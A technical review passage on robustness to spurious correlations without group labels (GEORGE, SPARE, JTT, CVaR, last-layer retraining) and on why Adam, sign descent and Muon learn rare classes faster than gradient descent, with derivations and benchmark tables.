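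GEORGE assumes that the minority occupies its own region of feature space, so its success depends on the features. On CelebA it reached 53.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO with true group labels. Blond men made up 14% of the cluster that matched them best. With features from a separate, pretrained network, they made up 93% of their best-matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. The pretrained features did worse than the network's own on the other datasets, so neither choice is better on every dataset.

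SPARE clusters the network's outputs instead, within the first few epochs. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derive the timing from a two-layer network that behaves almost linearly at the start of training. In a dataset of $n$ examples with two classes, let $n_c$ be the size of class $c$, let $n_{c,s}$ be the number of its examples with spurious feature $s$, and let $n_{c',s}$ be the same number for the other class. After $t$ steps, the contributions of the core feature $v_c$ and the spurious feature $v_s$ to the output are approximately proportional to

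$$t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

In a dataset with two classes of 1,000 images whose backgrounds match the class 95% of the time, the counts in the numerators are 1,000 for the core feature and 950 − 50 = 900 for the background. If the background feature is twice as large as the core feature, its contribution grows 3.6 times as fast. The background feature pushes the outputs of majority and minority examples in opposite directions, so they form separate clusters. If this feature is weak or only loosely correlated with the label, noise can hide the difference.

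SPARE then samples examples from small clusters more often. It reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA. Its advantage was larger on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are both spurious features. SPARE reached 76.9%, compared with 55.8% for JTT and 50.6% for EIIL. JTT and EIIL had placed many minority examples with the majority, and correcting for one spurious feature made the networks rely more on the other.

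### Minimizing the loss on the hardest examples

Distributionally robust optimization can also work without group labels by minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the share $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss. If a group makes up at least $\alpha$ of the training data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR, so minimizing CVaR limits the loss of every such group, however the groups are defined.

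Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version. For a chosen threshold $\eta$, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta,\,0)^2\right]$$

where $z$ is a training example. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no effect, and the others count by the square of the excess. The guarantee requires a lower bound on the smallest group's share, but no record of who belongs to it. In a test of text autocompletion for tweets, crowdworkers typing tweets in African-American English were the minority. In simulations based on their ratings, the method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%.

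The guarantee is only an upper limit, and it can be loose. The hardest examples may come from many groups, in which case most of the training weight goes to examples outside the worst group. When Liu and colleagues trained with CVaR on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the hardest examples kept changing during training, between 1% and 10%. JTT has a similar weakness if it updates its error set too often. Recomputing the set every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% for every 50.

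### Mislabeled examples look like a minority

Several of these methods treat examples that a network learns late or fits poorly as members of a minority, but mislabeled examples show the same pattern. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of exceptions to earlier findings that networks fit correctly labeled examples before randomly labeled ones.

JTT can give mislabeled examples much more weight in training. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 minority examples and 500 mislabeled majority examples, and the first network misclassifies exactly these 600. With $\lambda = 20$, the mislabeled examples count as 10,000 examples, the minority as 2,000 and the remaining data as 9,400. Mislabeled examples then make up 47% of the weighted data, up from 5%.

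CVaR is even more vulnerable to mislabeled examples. If $\alpha$ is 1% and 2% of the labels are wrong, the 1% of examples with the highest loss may all be mislabeled. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers, since protecting groups requires giving high-loss examples more weight and resisting outliers requires giving them less.

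### Retraining only the last layer

A small set of group labels can be enough if it is used to retrain only part of the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes deep feature reweighting, which trains a network with ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a group-balanced part of the validation data. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that favors using few features. The method fits this layer on ten random balanced subsets and averages the results.

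The method assumes that ERM has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain gray. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a network trained without any minority examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

They compared worst-group test accuracies, in percent, with published results for other methods:

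| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Last layer and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Whole network and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets without any group labels for the training set. Using data from outside the training set seems to matter. When Yang, Gan and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced training images instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.1% on CelebA but only 44.5% on UrbanCars, where group DRO reached 75.2%.

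A new last layer also cannot supply features that the network never learned. In *Change is Hard*, balancing the data for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with class imbalance. It gave no gain on datasets where the main problem was a rare attribute, but balancing the data for the earlier layers raised worst-group accuracy on those datasets by 1.1 points.

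### What happens without labeled validation data?

Most of these methods remove group labels from training but still use them to choose settings:

| Method | Labels for training | Labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Class labels only | Optional; worst-class accuracy can replace worst-group accuracy |
| Group weights, group DRO | Group label for every example | Usually group labels |
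| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small balanced set | Group labels |
| JTT, LfF, EIIL, CVaR | No group labels | Group labels in most experiments |
| SPARE | No group labels | Group labels to choose the epoch, or visual inspection |
| GEORGE | No group labels | No group labels; accuracy on the worst cluster |

All of these methods need group labels on test data to measure worst-group accuracy. An experiment that tunes an optimizer for worst-group accuracy also needs group labels on validation data, even if the optimizer never uses them.

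Liu and colleagues measured how much the validation labels contribute. They tuned three methods once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy, which requires no group labels. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
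| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

When tuned on validation data with group labels, plain ERM reached 72.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, better than JTT tuned without those labels. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, which are the conditions where re-weighting loses its effect.

Few labels may be enough, however. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) worked as well as the full set.

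A better selection rule can replace many of these labels. *Change is Hard* introduced SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark that covers 20 methods and 12 datasets, with group labels available in both training and validation, in validation only, or in neither. On six datasets, choosing the stopping point by worst-class accuracy gave worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points lower than with a perfect choice, compared with 15.0 points lower when choosing by average accuracy. The gap for worst-class accuracy was largest on CelebA, at 5.0 points, where blond men are only a small part of the blond class.

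With no group labels in training or validation, the methods designed for missing labels had little or no advantage over ERM. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 57.8% for CVaR and 52.9% for LfF. Oversampling the rare classes gave 64.3%, although most of that gain came from one collection of chest X-rays with strong class imbalance. Last-layer retraining with balanced classes did best, at 66.2%.

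Some benchmark results also benefit from group information other than explicit labels. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so even average accuracy on it reflects the minority groups. GEORGE, which used no group labels, reached 83.3% with this validation set but 76.2% when Sohoni and colleagues weighted the validation images to match the skewed training set.

Noisy group labels can make accuracy on a minority group look much higher than it is. Suppose that a class has 9,900 majority and 100 minority validation images, that the model is 95% accurate on the majority and 40% accurate on the minority, and that 2% of the images in each group have the wrong group label. The images labeled as minority then include 98 true minority images and 198 majority images, so the measured minority accuracy is 77% instead of 40%. Inferred groups can also overstate accuracy. On CelebA,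 ERM's accuracy was 95.7% on average, 56.7% on the worst cluster that GEORGE found, and 40.3% on the true worst group, so the clusters revealed a serious problem but understated its size.

Recent evaluations show progress, but the methods still depend on group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), one of several newer proposals, uses the model's uncertainty to detect reliance on spurious features. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that all the methods in its comparison still use group information to choose the final model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested corrections with group labels inferred by SpRAy, an automatic procedure, and found that the corrections usually worked less well than with true labels.

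The most favorable recent result comes from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). Its method uses no group labels in training or validation, and it beat ERM and GEORGE on almost every benchmark. It roughly matched methods with labeled validation data on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored-MNIST, but trailed them on a version of MNIST in which one digit is rare.

### Why data alone cannot identify the right groups

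Training data can be consistent with either of two features being spurious. Suppose digit and color each agree with a binary label in 90% of training images, independently of each other within each class. The digit could be the core feature, with color agreeing with the label in only 10% of images at test time, or the roles could be reversed. The training data would look the same in both cases.

For a test image whose digit points to label 1 and whose color points to label 0, the odds in favor of label 1 are $0.9 \times 0.9$ to $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 81 to 1, in the first world and 1 to 81 in the second. A method that receives only images and labels has to treat the image the same way in both worlds, so if it is right 99% of the time in one, it is right 1% of the time in the other. More training data would not help, because the extra examples would also look the same in both.

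The methods above get around this by adding an assumption. JTT, LfF and SPARE assume in different ways that the network learns the spurious feature first. EIIL assumes that the reference model relies on that feature, and CVaR assumes that the relevant group has a high loss and exceeds a certain size. Creager and colleagues state in their theoretical analysis that EIIL needs prior knowledge of the spurious feature, or a model that already extracts it, to find the most informative environments.

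Sohoni and colleagues argue that a large accuracy gap between two groups within a class always leaves some trace in the network's features, which clustering might find. If the groups had identical features, the network would be equally accurate on both. But mislabeled examples, inherently difficult examples and differences that nobody cares about leave traces too. The data can suggest candidate groups, but choosing among them requires knowledge of the task.

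Supplying that knowledge can take little effort. On a subset of ImageNet with no known spurious features, Yang, Gan and colleagues looked at SPARE's clusters from a few early epochs and saw that the network was using green leaves to recognize insects and misclassifying many frogs on leaves as insects. Rebalancing the clusters raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. They found the problem without group labels, but they had to recognize that a leaf is not part of an insect, and they labeled the backgrounds by hand to measure the improvement.

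## Why does Adam learn rare classes faster than gradient descent?

Switching from gradient descent to Adam can speed up learning on rare classes without changing the loss. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, and a rare class contributes little to the gradient. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, which removes much of the difference between common and rare classes. Adam needs no information about how common each class is.

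### From Adam to sign descent

For each parameter $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size (or learning rate), $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how far back the averages reach, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The standard version also corrects both averages for the bias from starting at zero.

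If $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ are all zero, then $m = g$ and $\sqrt{v} = |g|$, which leaves only the sign of the gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_t)$$

Adam behaves much like sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, when an entry stays nearly constant for many steps. Suppose two entries stay at 0.1 and 0.0001. Gradient descent moves the first parameter 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about $\alpha$ per step. If an entry keeps changing sign, its positive and negative values cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, so Adam takes shorter steps for that parameter than sign descent does.

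### A quadratic with one parameter per class

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the effect of class frequency with a loss in which each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data:

$$f(w) = \sum_k \pi_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} w_k^2$$

The best value of every parameter is zero, so the size of $w_k$ measures the error on class $k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is $\pi_k w_k$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $w_k$ by $1 - \alpha\pi_k$, and after $t$ steps

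$$w_k(t) = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0)$$

The table shows the fraction of each class's initial error that remains after 100 steps, assuming the most common class makes up 9% of the data and every parameter starts at 1.

| Class's share of the data | Gradient descent, α = 1 | Gradient descent, α = 10 | Gradient descent, α = 25 | Sign descent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.01% | 0% | grows 5-billion-fold | 0% |
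| 1% | 37% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 78% | 0% |

Rare classes learn faster with a larger step size $\alpha$, but the most common class limits how large it can be. If $\alpha$ is above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the share of the most common class, that class's parameter overshoots zero at every step. If $\alpha$ is above $2/\pi_1$, which is about 22 here, each overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges. Even at $\alpha = 1/\pi_1$, which brings the most common class's parameter to zero in a single step, the error for a class 1,000 times rarer shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

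Sign descent moves every parameter by $\alpha$ per step, regardless of the class's share of the data. Once a parameter is close to zero, it can jump back and forth across zero, so sign descent needs a small or shrinking step size to converge.

### Why a softmax classifier behaves similarly

In a real classifier, the probabilities of all classes depend on one another, so the quadratic does not apply directly. Consider a linear classifier with $c$ classes, in which the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot x$ and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k(x)$. For one example with label $y$, the first and second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to $w_k$ are

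$$\nabla = \left(p_k(x) - \mathbf{1}[y=k]\right)x, \qquad \nabla^2 = p_k(x)\left(1-p_k(x)\right)x x^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for examples of class $k$ and 0 for all others. The second derivative measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as $w_k$ moves. High curvature requires a small step size.

At the start of training, with all weights at zero, every probability is $1/c$, so the curvature is the same for every class. This changes once the model begins to assign examples to their correct classes. Suppose it gives class $k$ a probability of $p$ on that class's own examples and only about $1/c$ on all others. The examples of class $k$ then dominate both derivatives, and averaging over the data gives

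$$\nabla \approx -(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar{x}_k, \qquad \nabla^2 \approx p(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar{H}_k$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ and $\bar{H}_k$ are the averages of $x$ and $xx^\top$ over class $k$. Both derivatives are proportional to $\pi_k$, as in the quadratic. Common classes have high curvature and force a small step size, while rare classes have small gradients and would need a large one. Dividing by the size of the gradient roughly divides by the curvature too, so Adam takes relatively longer steps for the classes where longer steps are safe.

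The approximation holds for classes whose share is much larger than $1/c$, and only along the path that training takes. When Kunstner and colleagues reversed the sign of all the weights Adam had reached, classes with larger gradients had lower curvature.

They prove a difference in speed for a special case in which all examples of a class are identical and the inputs of different classes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. With infinitely small steps from zero weights, the loss on class $k$ at time $t$ is

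$$\text{gradient descent: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_k t}\right), \qquad \text{sign descent: } \log\left(1+(c-1)e^{-2t}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means up to constant factors, for large $t$. Under gradient descent, a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the correct logit rises and all the others fall at the same speed for every class, so $\pi_k$ does not appear. (The printed theorem has $-ct$ in the exponent, but the dynamics in its proof lead to $-2t$.) A single enormous gradient step would also solve this problem, so the theorem is informative only about small steps.

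Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, prove a similar result for steps of ordinary size. Their model learns only how often each of $d$ words occurs, by adjusting one logit per word until the predicted probabilities match Zipf's law. The gradient for a word is its predicted probability minus its true frequency. Both are tiny for rare words, so the gradient is tiny too, even when the logit is far from its correct value. With 10,000 words, the loss starts at about 2.6. After 1,000 steps, the bounds guarantee a loss of at most 2.5 for gradient descent with a step size of 2, and at most 0.15 for sign descent. They also prove that the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to $d$.

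Yadav and colleagues arrived at this model by simplifying a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They froze everything except the output layer, then removed the attention mechanism, and finally gave every word the same input. Sign descent kept its advantage over SGD at each stage.

### How the vocabulary size matters

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how the advantage grows with the number of words. Their model predicts the next word from the current one, using a linear function and squared loss. If the word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction $r$ of its initial value is approximately

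$$\text{gradient descent: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\,1-r}, \qquad \text{sign descent: on the order of } \sqrt{d/r}$$

For 50,000 words and $r = 0.1$, gradient descent needs about 8,500 steps and sign descent about 260. For $r = 0.5$, both need about 100, so sign descent is faster only when the model has to fit the data well.

Under Zipf's law, the words ranked 100 to 1,000 make up about as much of the text as those ranked 1,000 to 10,000. Gradient descent fits words up to a rank roughly proportional to the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps reduces the loss by about the same amount, until training reaches the rarest words.

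The result depends on the heavy tail. If the frequencies are proportional to $1/k^2$ instead of $1/k$, a few common words account for most of the loss. The number of steps gradient descent needs then does not depend on $d$, while the number sign descent needs is still proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The analysis covers full-batch training without momentum and assumes that the step size for sign descent is chosen for the planned length of training. Measurements on real web text agreed well with the predictions.

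### Making easy image datasets hard for gradient descent

In the GPT-2 experiment by Kunstner and colleagues, the rarest words, which together made up a tenth of the text, had a higher loss after 15,000 steps of SGD than at the start. Language models differ from image classifiers in many ways besides word frequencies, so the researchers also changed the class frequencies in image datasets.

They first added 10,240 rare classes to the ten digits of MNIST by copying images and drawing a small barcode in one corner of each copy. Each combination of digit and barcode was a new class with five images, compared with about 5,000 for each original digit, and the rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, where every class had five images, gradient descent reached negligible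 error within 200 steps. The difficulty therefore came from the imbalance, not from the barcodes or having only five images per class.

The second test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SGD and Adam reduced the training loss of a ResNet-18 image network about equally fast on a subset with ten images per class. On a subset of similar size with class frequencies proportional to $1/k$, SGD fell behind, mainly on the rare classes. A vision transformer showed the same pattern.

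Kunstner and colleagues then examined which part of Adam matters. Normalized gradient descent follows the gradient's direction with steps of equal length, while sign descent also changes the direction. When they trained the last layer of a small transformer, normalization and momentum helped somewhat, but sign descent reduced the gap between common and rare words much more and performed about as well as Adam. Every run used the full dataset at each step, so random variation between batches cannot explain the result. Giving rare classes larger loss weights also helped SGD, which supports the view that imbalance causes the gap.

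Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tested how the direction and length of optimizer steps affect the training of a language model with 160 million parameters. Training worked about as well as with Adam when steps combined Adam's direction with SGD's length, and about as badly as with SGD when they combined SGD's direction with Adam's length.

### When gradient descent keeps up

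Heavy-tailed classes do not slow gradient descent if all the inputs are nearly orthogonal, including those within a class. Each example then has its own direction in parameter space, and gradient descent learns all examples at the same speed, regardless of how many share a label. Kunstner and colleagues confirmed this with random inputs in more dimensions than there were examples. Inputs with mean 0 were nearly orthogonal, and gradient descent fit all classes quickly. Shifting the mean to 1 gave all the inputs a common component, and the rare classes fell behind. Representations in transformers also tend to share such a component, so the experiment with mean 1 resembles language models more closely.

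Gradient descent also catches up if training lasts long enough and the model can fit all the data. In another experiment with a linear model, the loss on the rarest classes fell below its initial value only after 1,000 steps, but by 10,000 steps gradient descent had reduced the loss on every class. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Over 80 passes through a small dataset, SGD reached near-zero training loss, though more slowly than Adam. In a single pass through a dataset 100 times as large, SGD's loss stayed higher than Adam's.

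Most of these experiments measure only training loss, but in the GPT-2 experiment, Adam's advantage on rare words also appeared in the validation loss. This result does not show that Adam helps a minority group whose examples contradict a spurious feature.

### Batch size, noise and architecture

*Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) reports that the gap between Adam and SGD stayed as large or grew when every step used the full dataset, because Adam benefited more than SGD from the reduction in noise. This is evidence against an older explanation of Adam's advantage, which is that gradients in language models occasionally contain very large random errors and Adam's normalization dampens them. If that were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk.

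Small batches can even eliminate the gap between Adam and SGD. Srećković and colleagues trained their model on 1.3 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and tuned both optimizers carefully. With 64 sequences per batch, SGD with strong momentum matched Adam and had no particular difficulty with rare words. With 1,024 sequences per batch (about 524,000 tokens, as in the GPT-2 experiment), SGD did worse on all words, especially rare ones. SGD also slightly outperformed Adam on a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 850,000 steps with very small batches.

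For a fixed amount of text, the smaller batches allow 16 times as many steps. This fits the quadratic, in which gradient descent's progress on a class depends on the number of steps. A heavy tail therefore makes SGD slow per step, but does not necessarily make it worse by the end of a training run with many small-batch steps.

Sign descent benefits from large batches because they make the sign more reliable. If a gradient entry has a true value $g$ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per example, its average sign over random batches of size $B$ is

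$$\text{erf}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\,\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

The error function, erf, is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. For $g/\sigma = 0.01$, the average movement is 6% of a full step with 64 examples and 25% with 1,024.

The problem can be worse with rare classes. In the word-frequency model of Yadav and colleagues, the 100th most common of 10,000 words makes up 0.1% of the text, ten times its initial predicted probability, so its logit should rise. But only 6% of random batches of 64 words contain it. Sign descent raises the logit on those batches and lowers it by the same amount on the other 94%, so the logit falls on average. In their experiments, sign descent without momentum had a higher loss than SGD with batches of 64 and 1,024 words, and a lower loss with batches of 32,768. Adam averages the gradient over several batches before normalizing it. In the main comparison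 by Srećković and colleagues, it performed about equally well on language models at all batch sizes.

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, provide evidence that common words limit SGD's step size in large models. They found much larger gradients in the output layer for common words than for rare ones, as well as sudden spikes in whole layers. To limit both, they capped the size of each word's momentum in the output layer and of each layer's update. With both caps, SGD remained stable at a step size of 300 instead of 0.5. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered the validation loss from 3.95 to 2.60, compared with 2.51 for Adam. Neither cap alone was enough.

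Adam's advantage also has causes other than class imbalance. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on human DNA, using a vocabulary of five symbols, four of them about equally common. SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. On a task that predicts a numerical property of molecules and has no classes, SGD's final loss was about 20% higher.

Heavy-tailed classes also do not guarantee that Adam beats SGD. Zhang and colleagues first reproduced the gap for a vision transformer on heavy-tailed ImageNet. Switching to a more recent network design and capping the size of the gradient shrank the gap by about 93%. On ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset whose 19,167 classes are also heavy-tailed, SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's with ResNet-50 but 15.5% higher with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that borrows features from transformers. Larger batches shifted the advantage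 toward Adam in most settings, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the network.

In language models, much of Adam's advantage comes from the output layer, which has a separate row of parameters for each word. When Zhang and colleagues used Adam for that layer and SGD for the rest of a small GPT model, the gap between SGD and Adam shrank by 69%. It shrank by 33% when they used Adam only for the input embeddings, which also have one row per word, and by about 11% when they used it only for the normalization layers. These results fit the class-frequency explanation, which predicts the largest effect where each parameter belongs to a single word.

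## Why does Muon learn common and rare patterns at similar rates?

Adam evens out learning separately for each parameter, but a pattern in a hidden layer usually involves many parameters, and each parameter contributes to many patterns. Muon instead treats the layer's weights as a matrix, splits the gradient into separate patterns, and takes an equally large step along each, however common it is in the data.

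### Splitting a gradient into patterns

A weight matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns turns $d$ input numbers into $k$ output numbers, and its gradient $G$ has the same shape. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each part links an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strong the link is. The input directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

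The gradient adds up contributions from all the training examples, so a pattern that many examples share tends to have a large singular value and a rare pattern a small one. Gradient descent moves the weights along each pattern in proportion to its singular value. Spectral gradient descent (SpecGD) sets all the nonzero singular values to 1 first:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top$$

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does the same to a running average of the gradients. SpecGD is therefore Muon without momentum and with an exact SVD. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with Muon.

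Computing an SVD at every step would be too slow for a large network, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a polynomial that changes every singular value $s$ to

$$a s + b s^3 + c s^5$$

PyTorch's default coefficients are 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315. With these coefficients, one round turns singular values of 1 and 0.01 into 0.70 and 0.034, which reduces a hundredfold difference to a twentyfold one. After five rounds, both values are about 0.70, so the difference is gone even though neither is exactly 1.

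Muon is meant only for the weight matrices of hidden layers. The PyTorch documentation recommends a standard optimizer such as AdamW, a variant of Adam, for biases and embeddings, and the original implementation also uses Adam for a language model's output layer. When a language model learns rare words faster with Muon than with SGD, some of the improvement may therefore come from Adam.

Shampoo, an older optimizer from 2018, has the same simplified form. It keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, and multiplies the momentum by $L^{-1/4}$ on the left and $R^{-1/4}$ on the right. Without any averaging over time, $L = U\Sigma^2U^\top$ and $R = V\Sigma^2V^\top$, so the update is

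$$L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4} = U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^\top = UV^\top$$

### Steepest descent under three norms

Normalized gradient descent, sign descent and SpecGD all solve the same problem with a different limit on the size of the step. For a small step $-\eta\Delta$, the loss falls by about $\eta\langle G, \Delta\rangle$, where $\langle G, \Delta\rangle$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The best direction is therefore

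$$\Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le 1}\, \langle G, \Delta\rangle$$

and it depends on the norm that measures the size of $\Delta$. Take the gradient

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has singular values 4 and 2. The stronger pattern weights the two inputs equally, and the weaker one depends on their difference.

| Norm | What it measures | Method | Step $\Delta$ | Singular values of the step in the example |
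|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | Root of the sum of squared entries | Normalized gradient descent | $G/\lVert G\rVert_F$ | 0.89 and 0.45 |
| Max | Largest absolute entry | Sign descent | $\text{sign}(G)$ | 2 and 0 |
| Spectral | Largest singular value | SpecGD | $UV^\top$ | 1 and 1 |

Normalized gradient descent keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between the patterns, while SpecGD gives them equal weight. Sign descent replaces all four entries with 1, which removes the weaker pattern. For a diagonal gradient with entries 4 and 2, which has the same singular values, sign descent would take the same step as SpecGD. So whether sign descent balances two patterns depends on how they are spread over the matrix entries.

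With momentum, the three methods become normalized momentum descent, Signum and Muon. Vasudeva and colleagues compare these in many of their experiments.

### A linear model with imbalanced classes

Vasudeva and colleagues analyze a linear classifier with squared loss to see how equal steps affect rare classes. Class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the data. Each of its inputs is a mean vector of length $\mu$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The mean vectors of different classes are at right angles. The target output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

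In this setting, the weight matrix has one component per class, which links the direction of the class mean to the output for that class. Let $a_c$ be the size of this component, starting at zero. Averaged over all possible data, the gradient pushes $a_c$ upward with strength

$$r_c = \mu p_c - (\mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2)\, a_c$$

The singular values of the gradient are these $r_c$. At the start they equal $\mu p_c$, so they are proportional to the class shares. Learning ends when $r_c = 0$, at

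$$a_c^* = \frac{\mu p_c}{\mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2}$$

After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the two methods have reached

$$\text{gradient descent: } a_c^*\left(1 - \left(1-\eta(\mu^2p_c+\sigma^2)\right)^t\right), \qquad \text{SpecGD: } \min(\eta t,\; a_c^*)$$

With gradient descent, each component approaches its final value exponentially, and faster for common classes. SpecGD raises every component by $\eta$ per step until that component reaches its final value.

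In Vasudeva and colleagues' example, three classes have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.125$ and $\eta = 0.01$. Under gradient descent, the three components take about 160, 235 and 308 steps to shrink their remaining distance to the final value to 37% (the time constant). SpecGD finishes them in about 80, 71 and 62 steps. The rarest class finishes first because its final value is the lowest.

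| Step | Gradient descent: 50% class | 30% class | 20% class | SpecGD: 50% class | 30% class | 20% class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 62 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Both methods end at the same solution, so SpecGD's advantage in this model is temporary. That solution still favors the common classes, because the benefit of a larger component for a rare class is small compared with the noise it adds to predictions for all other inputs.

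Stopping early can even be better for the rarest class. Its loss starts at 0.5 and, after 62 steps, falls to 0.15 with SpecGD and 0.40 with gradient descent. SpecGD's other two components then keep growing and add noise to the predictions, which raises the rarest class's loss to 0.17.

The formulas assume unlimited data and weights that start at zero. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and small random starting weights, both methods stayed close to the predicted curves, and so did Muon with a momentum of 0.9. Sign descent and Adam learned the three components more evenly than gradient descent, but their weights took time to line up with the class directions. SpecGD had the lowest loss on the rarest class early in training.

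### Why normalizing gradient descent is not enough

SpecGD takes much longer steps than gradient descent in this example, so the table compares speed as well as balance. A larger step size would speed up gradient descent, but it would shorten all three time constants by the same factor. Similarly, normalized gradient descent divides the whole gradient by a single number, so with small steps it follows the same path as gradient descent, only at a different speed.

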